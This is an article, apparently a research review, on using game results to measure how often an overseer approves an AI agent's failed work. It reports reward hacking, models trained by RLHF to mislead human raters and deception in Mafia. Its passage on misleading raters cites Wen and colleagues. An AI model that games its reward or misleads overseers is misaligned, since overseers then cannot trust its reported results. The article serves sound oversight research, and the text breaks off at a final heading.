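# Using game outcomes to measure where an overseer's approval and an agent's success diverge

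## Why approval is hard to check, and what games add

People who build AI agents judge the agents' work, then accept it, send it back, or use the verdict to train the agent further. The judge may be a person, a program or another AI model, and any of these can approve work that failed. For most kinds of work, it is hard to tell how often this happens because there is no more reliable verdict to compare with the judge's. But in a game, the rules determine who won or how many points a player scored, whatever the judge thought of the play, so a researcher can check the judge's verdicts against the results.

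In the word game Codenames, for example, a clue-giver knows which words on a board belong to the team and offers one word and a number. A guesser then tries to find that many of the team's words. Suppose the team's words are "boat", "wave" and "sand", and "bank" belongs to the other side. An AI agent gives the clue "shore, three". A judge calls it a good clue because boats, waves and sand all go with a shore, but doesn't look at the other side's words. The guesser picks "sand", then "bank", which ends the turn with only one of the three words found.

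The judge in this story is the overseer, the person, program or model that judges an agent's work. Its judgments may be used to train the agent. Approval is the overseer's favourable verdict, which can also be a rating or a predicted score. The outcome is what the game records independently of the overseer, which here was one correct guess followed by a wrong one. The true score is the score the rules assign. With one point per word found, the overseer expected a score of three, but the true score was one.

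The error does more damage once the agent learns from it. Suppose the agent could also have given the clue "sail, two", and the guesser would have found "boat" and "wave". The overseer would expect two points from "sail" and three from "shore", and so would prefer "shore", although the true scores are two and one. An agent trained on this overseer's scores will learn to give more clues like "shore". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified if the proxy used in training, r̃(x, y), fails to preserve the order in which the true objective, r\*(x, y), ranks the outputs y for a situation x, as the overseer's scores do here.

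Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not achieve the intended goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for the amount of bleach it uses, which normally rises with the amount of cleaning, it might pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach case illustrates Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success well enough in normal use stops tracking it once something optimises hard for that measure.

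People are too slow to score every attempt in a training run, so developers usually collect a sample of human judgments and use it to train a reward model, a network that predicts the overseer's preferences. Training an agent on the reward this model supplies is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes actual correctness, the ratings people give under time pressure, and the training reward that imitates those ratings. The training reward also misses the errors that raters consistently miss, and it may introduce others. If an agent exploits the reward model with output that any person would immediately reject, a human check can still catch the problem, but not if the output fools the person too.

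### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot fully check

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they have defined it in two slightly different ways. Amodei and colleagues focused on the time that evaluation takes. The cleaning robot's owner wants to know how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals such as visible dirt on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as how to supervise systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. More evaluation time would solve the first problem but might not help at all with the second.

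For software, reviewers' limited attention already looks like a more pressing problem than the difficulty of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before the code becomes too difficult for experts. They also know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using the proposed scalable oversight methods in production.

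An overseer may approve faulty work because the fault isn't visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a visible check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that caused no visible failure. Participants readily identified the faulty code when something visibly failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining confident. Their own checks were often too generic to expose them.

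Checking more carefully does not reliably fix this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate study, the researchers told 192 participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and let them question it. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

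Both teams could count these mistakes because they already knew which code and which answers were wrong, but nobody knows this in the tasks that motivate the research. That is true almost by definition, because if success were easy to test reliably, developers would train the agent on the test and would not need a fallible overseer. Without such a test, an overseer's errors are as hard to find as the agent's. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this difficulty as an obstacle to verifying any oversight method, since people struggle to evaluate exactly the tasks for which they would want one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that steps in a mathematical argument often have verifiable answers, whereas open-ended agent work often does not. The survey calls it premature, on present evidence, to rank oversight methods for production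 agents.

### Sandwiching

One way around the missing label is to run a sandwiching experiment. A weak overseer supervises the agent, and the result is graded afterwards against a stronger standard that the experimenter withholds from the overseer. The name comes from the AI model's capability at the task, which falls between that of the overseer and that of the experts who do the grading.

Bowman and colleagues, who developed the design from a 2021 proposal, describe it as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any means except consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded, and the experts then check whether they were right. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the experiment. For example, they ask whether a group without a clinician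 or access to the medical literature could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because outside the experiment there will be no experts to check the result.

In their own experiment, the researchers used questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants used an unreliable chatbot to help answer either exam questions from many specialist subjects or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. With the chatbot, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than it did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. For each task, the researchers excluded one of the five participants for doing too well unaided, because the sandwich design requires overseers who are worse at the task than the chatbot.

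Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found the exam-question results less encouraging. Participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to reach the correct answer. They suggest that part of the gain may come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which would raise accuracy without anyone catching the model in an error. An experimenter who knows the correct answer can therefore tell whether the overseer was right, but also needs some control over what the overseer knows to learn why.

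Known answers also made it possible to challenge a more alarming result. Wen and colleagues trained language models by RLHF and asked people to judge the output, giving them three minutes for a question about a long story and ten for a computer program. After training, people approved the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* For the story questions, the model was trained on passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough to determine the answer, and the reward model had not seen the story at all. Without that information, the model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When they repaired one of the settings, using a newer model that could take in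 the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgments. The reward hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the text again, so the missing text cannot fully explain it. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the original percentages are poor evidence of how strongly ordinary training produces the effect.

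### The label that a game supplies

A game can replace both the experts and the answer key. The experimenter lets the agent play, shows the overseer the play without the result, collects the verdict, and only then looks at the result. In the Codenames example, the judge would see the board and the clue but not the guesses. The experimenter can also choose the overseer's weakness, for instance by hiding half the board or by writing an overseer program that ignores certain words, as researchers have done in a simplified Codenames. New episodes are easy to produce because nobody has to write and check a question for each one. However, the weakness is artificial, so an overseer who misses a word because the experimenter hid it may not fail in the same way as a tired engineer who misses a defect.

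The idea of limiting how often an agent sees a game's score is about as old as the term scalable oversight. In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, but researchers evaluate it on all of them. They suggested starting with simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, and then moving on to Atari games. An Atari agent would get a small number of direct reward signals and otherwise have to rely on the score shown on the screen. In harder versions they proposed, the agent might be able to change the displayed score without changing the real one, or might have to pause the game to see the score. If the screen showed no score, the agent might have to ask how many points it got when a particular enemy ship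 blew up.

They were mainly interested in how quickly an agent could learn from so little reward. But a test of oversight needs the same setup, in which the agent learns from a signal that is easy to obtain and the researchers keep the true score for evaluation.

In some games, the overseer is also a player. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes experiments in which language models play both sides of Mafia, a party game where five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. A win for the villagers counts as successful oversight. As the models became more capable, they improved faster at detection than at deception, at least with this number of players. The overseer gives no separate verdict on a piece of work to compare with the result, so Mafia measures something different from the Codenames example.

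When the overseer gives a verdict and the game result counts only as success or failure, each episode falls into one of four groups.

| | The agent succeeded | The agent failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer approved | Approved success: the clue looked good and the guesser found all the intended words | Approved failure: the clue looked good and the guesser picked a wrong word |
| Overseer rejected | Rejected success: the clue looked bad and the guesser found the words anyway | Rejected failure: the clue looked bad and the guesser picked a wrong word |

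Both kinds of disagreement are errors by the overseer, and both distort training if the overseer's verdict serves as the reward. Rejecting a success teaches the agent to avoid something that works, perhaps an unusual clue whose point the overseer did not see. This wastes ability, but the work is sent back, and someone may look at it again. When the overseer approves a failure, the agent is rewarded for it and nobody has a reason to check the work again, as with the silent defects in the programming study. Training also tends to multiply this error, because an agent that searches for approval will keep returning to whatever earns it most easily, whether or not it works. The approved failure is therefore the case of interest.

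A single approved failure is not evidence of reward hacking. The agent may have given the best clue it could find, and the overseer may have misjudged it. To show reward hacking, a researcher has to follow the agent through training and find that it shifts toward work that raises approval without achieving the goal. In the Codenames example, the agent would give more and more clues like "shore", for which the overseer keeps predicting three points while the guesser keeps picking "bank".

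## How a game supplies the label of success

Whether an episode counts as an approved failure depends on how success is defined, and most games offer several definitions. In the Codenames example, a researcher who labels the clue "shore, three" by the words found would call it a failure, but one who uses the final result would call it a success if the team went on to win.

Experiments mostly use four kinds of label. One relies on an engine, a program that plays a game at a very high level and rates positions in it.

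| Label | What it describes | When it is available | How fine it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved puzzle or correct guess | One answer | Right after the answer | Right or wrong, or a count of right answers |
| Win or loss | A whole game, including the opponent's play | At the end of the game | Two values, or three with draws |
| Final score | Everything the rules reward during a game | At the end, often with a running total before that | Sometimes millions of possible values |
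| Engine evaluation of a move | One move in one position | As soon as the engine has analysed the position | In chess, hundredths of a pawn |

A game's rules alone determine whether a guess is correct, who won, and what the score is. But judging a puzzle solution requires an answer key, and an engine evaluation is another program's estimate.

### Puzzles, wins and scores

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 1,008 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has a fixed sequence of correct moves, and a model must match all of them to solve it, so a model that finds four moves out of five gets the same label as one that finds none. The label would be wrong if some other move won just as surely. Lichess therefore uses an engine's estimate of the winning chances to check that a puzzle does not have several winning solutions.

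Labeling a game as won or lost requires no answer key, but the result depends on every move by both players. An agent can make a serious mistake on move 12 and still win because its opponent makes a worse one on move 30. If an overseer approved move 12, the win makes that mistaken approval look correct. Replaying the game from move 12 can give a more specific label.

A loss may also have little to do with the quality of play. In ChessArena, a few models did worse than a player that chose legal moves at random, mainly because they failed to produce legal moves and forfeited. *VAM* (2026), which tests a training method for language models on chess, gives a model up to three attempts at a legal, readable move before counting the game as a resignation or forfeit. If an overseer approves an agent's plan and the agent then loses by writing a move in the wrong format, the episode looks like an approved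 failure, but it does not show that the overseer misjudged the chess. Researchers can separate such cases by recording how each game ended. Wins need a similar check, because an agent may have won by tampering with the game.

A numerical score can distinguish a narrow failure from a complete one, but game designers often award points for things other than winning. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the goal is to "ascend", but the score also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of game tests for language models, reports that players can win with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million points. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*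 (2022) reports that even the best agents' median score was several orders of magnitude below a typical human's winning score.

The game recorded these agents' scores correctly, but an overseer who thought they were making no progress towards winning would have been right, and comparing that judgment with the score would count it as an error. BALROG therefore replaces the score with an estimated probability of winning, based on human games. The researchers calculated how likely human players were to win after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level, and an agent receives the higher of the probabilities for the two levels it reached. This measure follows the goal more closely, but an agent that has rushed to a deep dungeon level unprepared may be less likely to win than the humans who reached it.

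*TextQuests* (2025) makes a similar change for Infocom's text adventures, whose scores reward exploration and cleverness. Players can finish games such as *Moonmist* and *Witness* without the maximum score, so the researchers count checkpoints on the way to the end. Atari scores have another drawback because they usually appear on the screen, where a reward model can learn to read them.

### Centipawns and centipawn loss

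Chess has no running score, and a win or loss is too coarse to label a single move, so researchers usually use Stockfish, a freely available engine that plays far better than any person. It gives evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), +100 means that one side is about a pawn better, and the number combines material with features such as king safety and piece activity.

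Centipawn loss measures how much a move worsens the position. With both evaluations taken from the point of view of the player who moves, VAM calculates it as

CPL = max(0, E_before − E_after).

If the evaluation falls from +50 to −100, the move has lost 150 centipawns. The evaluation before the move is already based on good play, so the engine's preferred move should lose about zero centipawns. No move can improve on best play, so the formula sets any apparent gain to zero.

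Researchers often average the loss over a player's moves, but *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) points out that a player can manipulate this average by prolonging a drawn game. A player who has lost 300 centipawns over 30 moves has an average loss of 10 centipawns. After another 30 moves that lose nothing, the average falls to 5. The paper uses the total loss instead, which would stay at 300.

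The game itself records a checkmate, but a centipawn evaluation comes from an engine. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) notes that an engine able to search to infinite depth would return only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. The finer values reflect the engine's limited search. The engine therefore fills the role of the human experts in a sandwiching experiment. It costs much less than they do and can grade every move, but it can be wrong. To save time, it discards most lines of play early, and Stockfish, according to its documentation, can miss short forced checkmates even at high search depths. An experimenter who uses engine labels should report the engine's version and the amount of search, and could check disputed moves with a longer search.

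### From centipawns to winning chances

A larger problem is that the same centipawn loss can have very different consequences. Lichess addresses it by converting an evaluation of c centipawns into a percentage:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1).

This simplifies to 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)). The curve is steepest at c = 0, where it passes through 50%, and flattens as either side nears a certain win.

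| Evaluation before the move | Evaluation after | Centipawn loss | Win% before | Win% after | Drop in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −100 | 100 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| 0 | −300 | 300 | 50.0 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| +1000 | +700 | 300 | 97.5 | 92.9 | 4.6 |

In a level position, a loss of 300 centipawns halves a player's chances. When the player is ten pawns ahead, the same loss still leaves them almost certain to win. If a researcher called every loss above 200 centipawns a failure, an overseer's approval of the move in the last row would count as an error, even though the move hardly affected the game.

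Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use the conversion in *Hallucinations on the Board* to test whether language models that comment on chess moves can tell good ones from bad. They call a move good if it is at most 10 percentage points worse than the engine's best move, an inaccuracy if it is up to 20 points worse, a mistake up to 30 and a blunder beyond that. By these limits, the move that loses 300 centipawns in the level position is a mistake, although Lichess describes a loss of that size as a major blunder. The move that loses 100 centipawns counts as good, although Hebbar and colleagues warn that such a loss can turn a drawn position into a lost one. The conversion makes losses comparable across positions, but someone still has to decide how large a loss counts as failure.

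They handle doubtful cases by leaving out the inaccuracies, which removes 60 of 325 positions. People routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, often for sound practical reasons, so a test that included them would partly measure agreement with an arbitrary limit. A study of overseers could do the same, but it would then provide no evidence about close calls.

The percentages also depend on who plays the rest of the game. Lichess uses games among players rated 2300 as its benchmark. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) grouped positions from human games by evaluation, to the nearest ten centipawns, then calculated how often players went on to win from each group, with separate curves for different ratings. Stockfish now scales its evaluations so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong copy of itself, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. The Lichess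 formula gives 59% for +1.00 and 50% for 0.00. The two scales measure slightly different things, because Lichess's percentages for the two players always add up to 100, with no separate share for draws.

### How DeliChess chose its scale

The choice of scale can determine whether a study finds an effect. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) studied whether people choose better chess moves after discussing them. Participants first solved three puzzles alone, then discussed them in a group chat and answered again individually. For each puzzle, they chose between Stockfish's best move and four plausible alternatives. The dataset's 107 dialogues contain 321 puzzle discussions about 24 different positions.

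By Stockfish's raw evaluations, the chosen moves became 0.944 pawns worse on average. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −14.832 to +12.945 pawns, so the result is compatible with either a large decline or a large improvement. The raw evaluation rose in 174 of the 321 discussions and fell in 97.

The researchers attribute the unstable average to extreme evaluations in the tactical puzzles, where some moves force checkmate. A forced checkmate has no natural value in pawns. VAM and *LLM CHESS* (2025), another test of language models, set it to 1,000 centipawns (10 pawns), but the raw DeliChess analysis had no such cap. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported 200 pawns when it reaches an endgame that its tables of solved positions show to be won. A few changes of that size can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones in the average.

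Zhu and colleagues therefore used three bounded measures for their main results. The table shows the mean gain after discussion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Score for the chosen move | Gain on all puzzles | Gain on endgames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Falls in equal steps with the move's rank among the five | +0.065 (0.041 to 0.089) | +0.031 (−0.002 to 0.064) |
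| Reciprocal rank | 1/r for the move ranked r | +0.079 (0.051 to 0.108) | +0.023 (−0.017 to 0.062) |
| Win–draw–loss | Probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw | +0.086 (0.058 to 0.114) | +0.065 (0.021 to 0.109) |

All three measures show that discussion helped on average, with the largest gains on tactical puzzles. On endgames, only the win–draw–loss measure shows a clear gain. This may be partly because ranks don't capture how much better one move is than another. Under reciprocal rank, switching from the second-best move to the best always adds half a point, whether both moves win easily or only one does. The win–draw–loss measure reflects that difference, but it relies on Stockfish's probability estimates.

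The researchers write that they used bounded measures because the raw estimate was unstable, which suggests that they chose a scale after seeing the data. The main finding does not depend on which bounded measure they chose, since all three give the same overall direction. It would still be safer to fix the scale before comparing an overseer's verdicts with the labels.

The DeliChess data also suggest that growing agreement is a weak sign of quality. When the share of the group backing the most popular answer grew, the reciprocal-rank score rose in 143 cases but fell in 102. In 60 discussions, at least one participant started with the best move, but the group's most common final answer was a different one. An overseer who approved answers because agreement had grown would often have approved a worse answer than the group began with.

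### When a verdict can be compared with a label

The overseer must not see the label before giving a verdict, because an overseer who knows that the agent won can find reasons to praise its play. Engine labels need particular care because they are immediately available to any overseer with access to the engine.

In Hebbar and colleagues' test, 41 of the 265 scored moves were mistakes or blunders. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 described 39 moves as bad, but the reported scores imply that only 5 of them were among the 41. With access to Stockfish and other chess tools, it described 43 moves as bad, including all 41. The researchers interpret the improvement mainly as a sign that the model can use an engine's evidence, not that it judges chess better. The result is useful for someone who plans to give overseers an engine, but that engine cannot also supply an independent label, because any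 error it makes will appear in both the verdict and the label.

The verdict and the label must also concern the same event. If an overseer rates a single move and the label is the result of the game, a disagreement may come from any of the other moves. A mismatch is harder to spot when the overseer rates the whole game but was asked to judge something other than success. *PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 91 card games against random opponents, then had five models rate the experience of play from records that included the outcome. In one game of *Authors*, the player won 13–0. GLM gave the game a 7 because progress was smooth, while Qwen gave it a 2 because there was little challenge or uncertainty. Qwen was judging challenge and uncertainty, not whether the player won, so its low rating should not be counted as a rejected success. Similarly, MiniMax gave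 a 7 to a game of *Palace* that the player lost, because the interaction was varied and coherent, and that rating should not be counted as an approved failure.

Even judges who value similar things may use a rating scale differently. Chai and colleagues compared pairs of judges who had given nearly the same ratings on 12 specific aspects of a game, such as mastery and immersion. In 31.5% of these comparisons, the judges' overall ratings differed by at least two points. After the researchers corrected for each pair's usual difference on other games, the share fell to 8.8%. If a study counts every rating of 6 or more as approval, some of the apparent differences between overseers may therefore reflect only how generously they rate. Asking each overseer whether the agent will win, or how many points it will score, avoids much of this problem.

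Finally, the label must not come from the judge under test, or from one likely to make the same mistakes. A language model that misreads a chess position may also accept another model's false description of it. Hebbar and colleagues scored 500 chess commentaries with GCC-Eval, an earlier method in which a language model judges the text using reference comments and engine analysis. They then broke each commentary into separate claims and had GPT-5.4 check them with chess tools. This check found at least half of the claims false in 264 commentaries, yet GCC-Eval gave 39.8% of those commentaries at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. A commentary can be relevant without being true, so this percentage is not a pure measure of approved errors, but a high rating did not guarantee that the facts were right.

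GPT-5.4 was also one of the models whose commentary the researchers evaluated, so their check is not fully independent either. The tools supply facts about the board, but GPT-5.4 selects the tool and interprets the result. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 as a checker on 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as false. It missed 48% of the claims without tools and 21% with tools.

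## Measures computed from approvals and outcomes

When every game has a verdict and a result, the data reduce to four counts: approved successes (AS), approved failures (AF), rejected successes (RS) and rejected failures (RF). These sum to N, the total number of games. Researchers combine the counts into several measures, which can disagree because they divide by different groups of games.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
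| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval-success gap | (AS + AF)/N − (AS + RS)/N | How far does the approval rate exceed the success rate? |
| Failed share of approvals | AF/(AS + AF) | If the overseer approved a game, how likely is it that the agent failed? |
| Approval rate among failures | AF/(AF + RF) | If the agent failed, how likely was the overseer to approve? |
| Rejection rate among successes | RS/(AS + RS) | If the agent succeeded, how likely was the overseer to reject? |
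| Change during training | Value after training − value before | Has training made the problem better or worse? |

Approved successes count toward both the approval rate and the success rate, so they cancel when the success rate is subtracted from the approval rate. The gap is therefore (AF − RS)/N, which rises with the number of approved failures (AF) and falls with the number of rejected successes (RS).

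### An example with 1,000 games

The numbers below are invented. An agent plays 1,000 games before and 1,000 games after training on an overseer's approval. The last column describes an unrelated agent and overseer.

| | Before training | After training | Unrelated case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved wins | 540 | 500 | 400 |
| Approved losses | 160 | 350 | 200 |
| Rejected wins | 60 | 50 | 200 |
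| Rejected losses | 240 | 100 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Win rate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Approval-success gap | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Failed share of approvals | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Approval rate among losses | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Rejection rate among wins | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

After training, the agent wins slightly less often, but its approval rate is 15 percentage points higher, so someone who saw only the approvals would think it had improved. It loses 50 more games, and the overseer approves 190 more losses. The overseer hasn't simply become more lenient in general, because its rejections of wins would then have fallen by much more than they did.

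In the unrelated case, the gap is zero because the 200 approved losses and 200 rejected wins cancel out, yet a third of the approvals are wrong. These errors don't matter to someone who only wants to estimate the agent's win rate, but someone who relies on individual approvals needs to know what share of them are wrong. A developer who uses the verdicts as a reward needs the approval rate among losses and the rejection rate among wins, because together they determine how much more reward the agent gets for winning than for losing.

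The overseer's overall error rate, (AF + RS)/N, can hide the same difference. It is 0.40 both after training and in the unrelated case, but approved losses make up 350 of the 400 errors after training and 200 of the 400 in the unrelated case.

### When only the agent's skill changes

The failed share of approvals can rise even if the overseer treats wins and losses exactly as before. Let s be the success rate, f the approval rate among failures and r the rejection rate among successes. Then

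failed share of approvals = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + (1 − r)s]

approval-success gap = f(1 − s) − rs.

The next table keeps the overseer's error rates from before training, f = 0.40 and r = 0.10, and changes only how often the agent wins.

| Win rate | Approval rate | Gap | Failed share of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
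| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

A weak agent loses often, so the overseer has more chances to approve a loss by mistake and fewer to approve a win correctly. At a win rate of 0.20, the gap is as large as the trained agent's, even though the overseer is no easier to fool than before. At a win rate of 0.90, the approval rate is the same as the trained agent's, but only one in 20 approvals is wrong.

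The formulas can also separate the effect of a change in the agent's win rate from the effect of a change in the overseer's error rates. The trained agent wins 55% of its games. At that win rate, the old error rates would give a gap of 0.125 and a failed share of 0.27. The actual values are 0.30 and 0.41, so most of the deterioration comes from the overseer approving losses more often.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for language models that grade other models' answers. If a grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones, its approval rate equals the true accuracy s when s = f/(f + r). With f = 30% and r = 10%, the approval rate overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above. The approval rate also changes less than the true accuracy, because replacing a wrong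 answer with a right one raises the expected number of approvals by only 1 − f − r, or 0.6 here.

The share of a diagnostic test's positive results that are correct depends on how common the condition is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. If half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but if 5% has it, only 19% are. Comparing two tests by this share is therefore misleading unless the condition is equally common in both groups tested. For the same reason, the share of approvals that end in failure is a poor way to compare overseers who judged agents of different strength.

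### When the overseer's error rates change as well

The approval rate among failures and the rejection rate among successes have the advantage that the success rate does not enter their formulas, but they can still change when an agent is trained on approval. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating the corresponding rates for medical tests as stable in practice, while noting that they can vary with the population. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* explains that this assumes only the patient's true condition affects the test result. For an overseer, this would mean that all losses are equally easy to recognise, whoever played the game. Training on approval can break this assumption by changing the kind of losses the agent produces.

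Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences even without such training. Two language models answered exam questions, and other models graded the answers. He measured each grader's quality with Youden's J (1 − f − r), which is the approval rate among successes minus the approval rate among failures. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that approves right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, with a confidence interval that included zero. On mathematics questions, its J was 0.52 for Qwen's answers and 0.40 for Gemma's, a difference that could have been due to chance.

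This matters if someone measures an overseer's error rates in one setting and uses them to correct approval rates in another. The standard correction is

estimated success rate = (approval rate − f)/(1 − f − r).

In the invented example, suppose a developer measured f = 0.40 and r = 0.10 before training, then stopped recording who won. After training, the approval rate is 0.85, and the correction gives an estimated win rate of (0.85 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.90. The true win rate is 0.55, so the corrected estimate is less accurate than the approval rate itself. The correction fails because the overseer now approves 78% of losses instead of 40%, and J has fallen from 0.50 to 0.13.

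Fiedler found a real case of this in the biology data. When he used one set of error rates to correct both models' scores, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Lee and colleagues show that the correction works when the success rate changes but f and r stay the same. In a game, a researcher can check this by measuring f and r again after training.

Wen and colleagues measured how often people approved language models' wrong answers before and after RLHF. For the story questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For computer programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one of the story settings, people's overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

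They calculated the approval rate among failures only on tasks that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise only because the trained model had stopped making easily spotted errors on easy questions, leaving failures that were always hard to catch. A game study can do the same by giving both agents the same starting positions and comparing the games that both lost. But this comparison leaves out positions that the original agent won and the trained agent lost, so the unrestricted rate is still worth reporting.

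Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the training set-up also applies to these numbers, which may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF. But Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness as a control. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause rather than training itself.

### The agent score difference

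All these rates describe work that an agent happened to produce. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead measure how much better an agent does by telling the truth. They take a question with one true and one false answer, instruct an agent to argue for the true answer, and record the probability that the overseer gives that answer. Then they repeat the process with an agent that argues for the false answer. The agent score difference is

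ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where each p is the overseer's probability for the answer that the agent defended. Suppose the overseer gives the truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying agent's answer 0.6. The difference is then log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means that truth earns more than falsehood, and a negative one means that lying pays better.

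Earlier experiments mostly compared oversight methods by the overseer's accuracy. Sudhir and colleagues object that accuracy depends heavily on what the agent chooses to say. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the overseer always believes it. In a test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so an overseer who believed everything would have had high accuracy. But the agent score difference for OpenTrust is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the agent would have scored just as well by arguing for a wrong answer.

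The same thing happens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. An overseer who accepts any answer with a probability above one half is right whenever the agent tells the truth and wrong whenever it lies. The overseer's accuracy therefore equals the fraction of the time the agent tells the truth, whether that is 90% or 10%, while the agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases.

They also object to the baseline. An overseer who hears a debate between two agents has more information than one who works alone, so higher accuracy may show only that extra information helps. Researchers had tried to avoid this problem by comparing debate with consultancy, where a single agent argues for a randomly assigned answer and the overseer can ask questions. But half the time, the overseer in consultancy hears only the case for the wrong answer. Debate may do better in this comparison because its overseer always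 hears both sides.

Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the overseer. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors because the logarithm of zero is infinite. This simplifies their formula to 2(p(true) − p(false)), which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The score was 1.24 when the overseer heard no argument, 1.23 when it heard a single argument without asking questions, and only 0.28 to 0.37 in consultancy, where it could question a lone agent. Being able to question the agent seems to have made the overseer easier to mislead. Debate had only a modest advantage over no argument, and the researchers describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

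In its squared-error form, the agent score difference closely resembles Youden's J, which also compares how an overseer treats good and bad work. J is computed from the agent's ordinary successes and failures, whereas Sudhir and colleagues ask the agent to argue both sides of the same question. In chess, a researcher could ask an agent to recommend the engine's best move and then, in the same position, a blunder. This would reveal weaknesses in the overseer before any agent had learned to exploit them. But the method works only if a model told to mislead does so about as well as one that learned to mislead from the reward, and it cannot measure how often an agent will mislead in practice.

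### When approval and outcome use different scales

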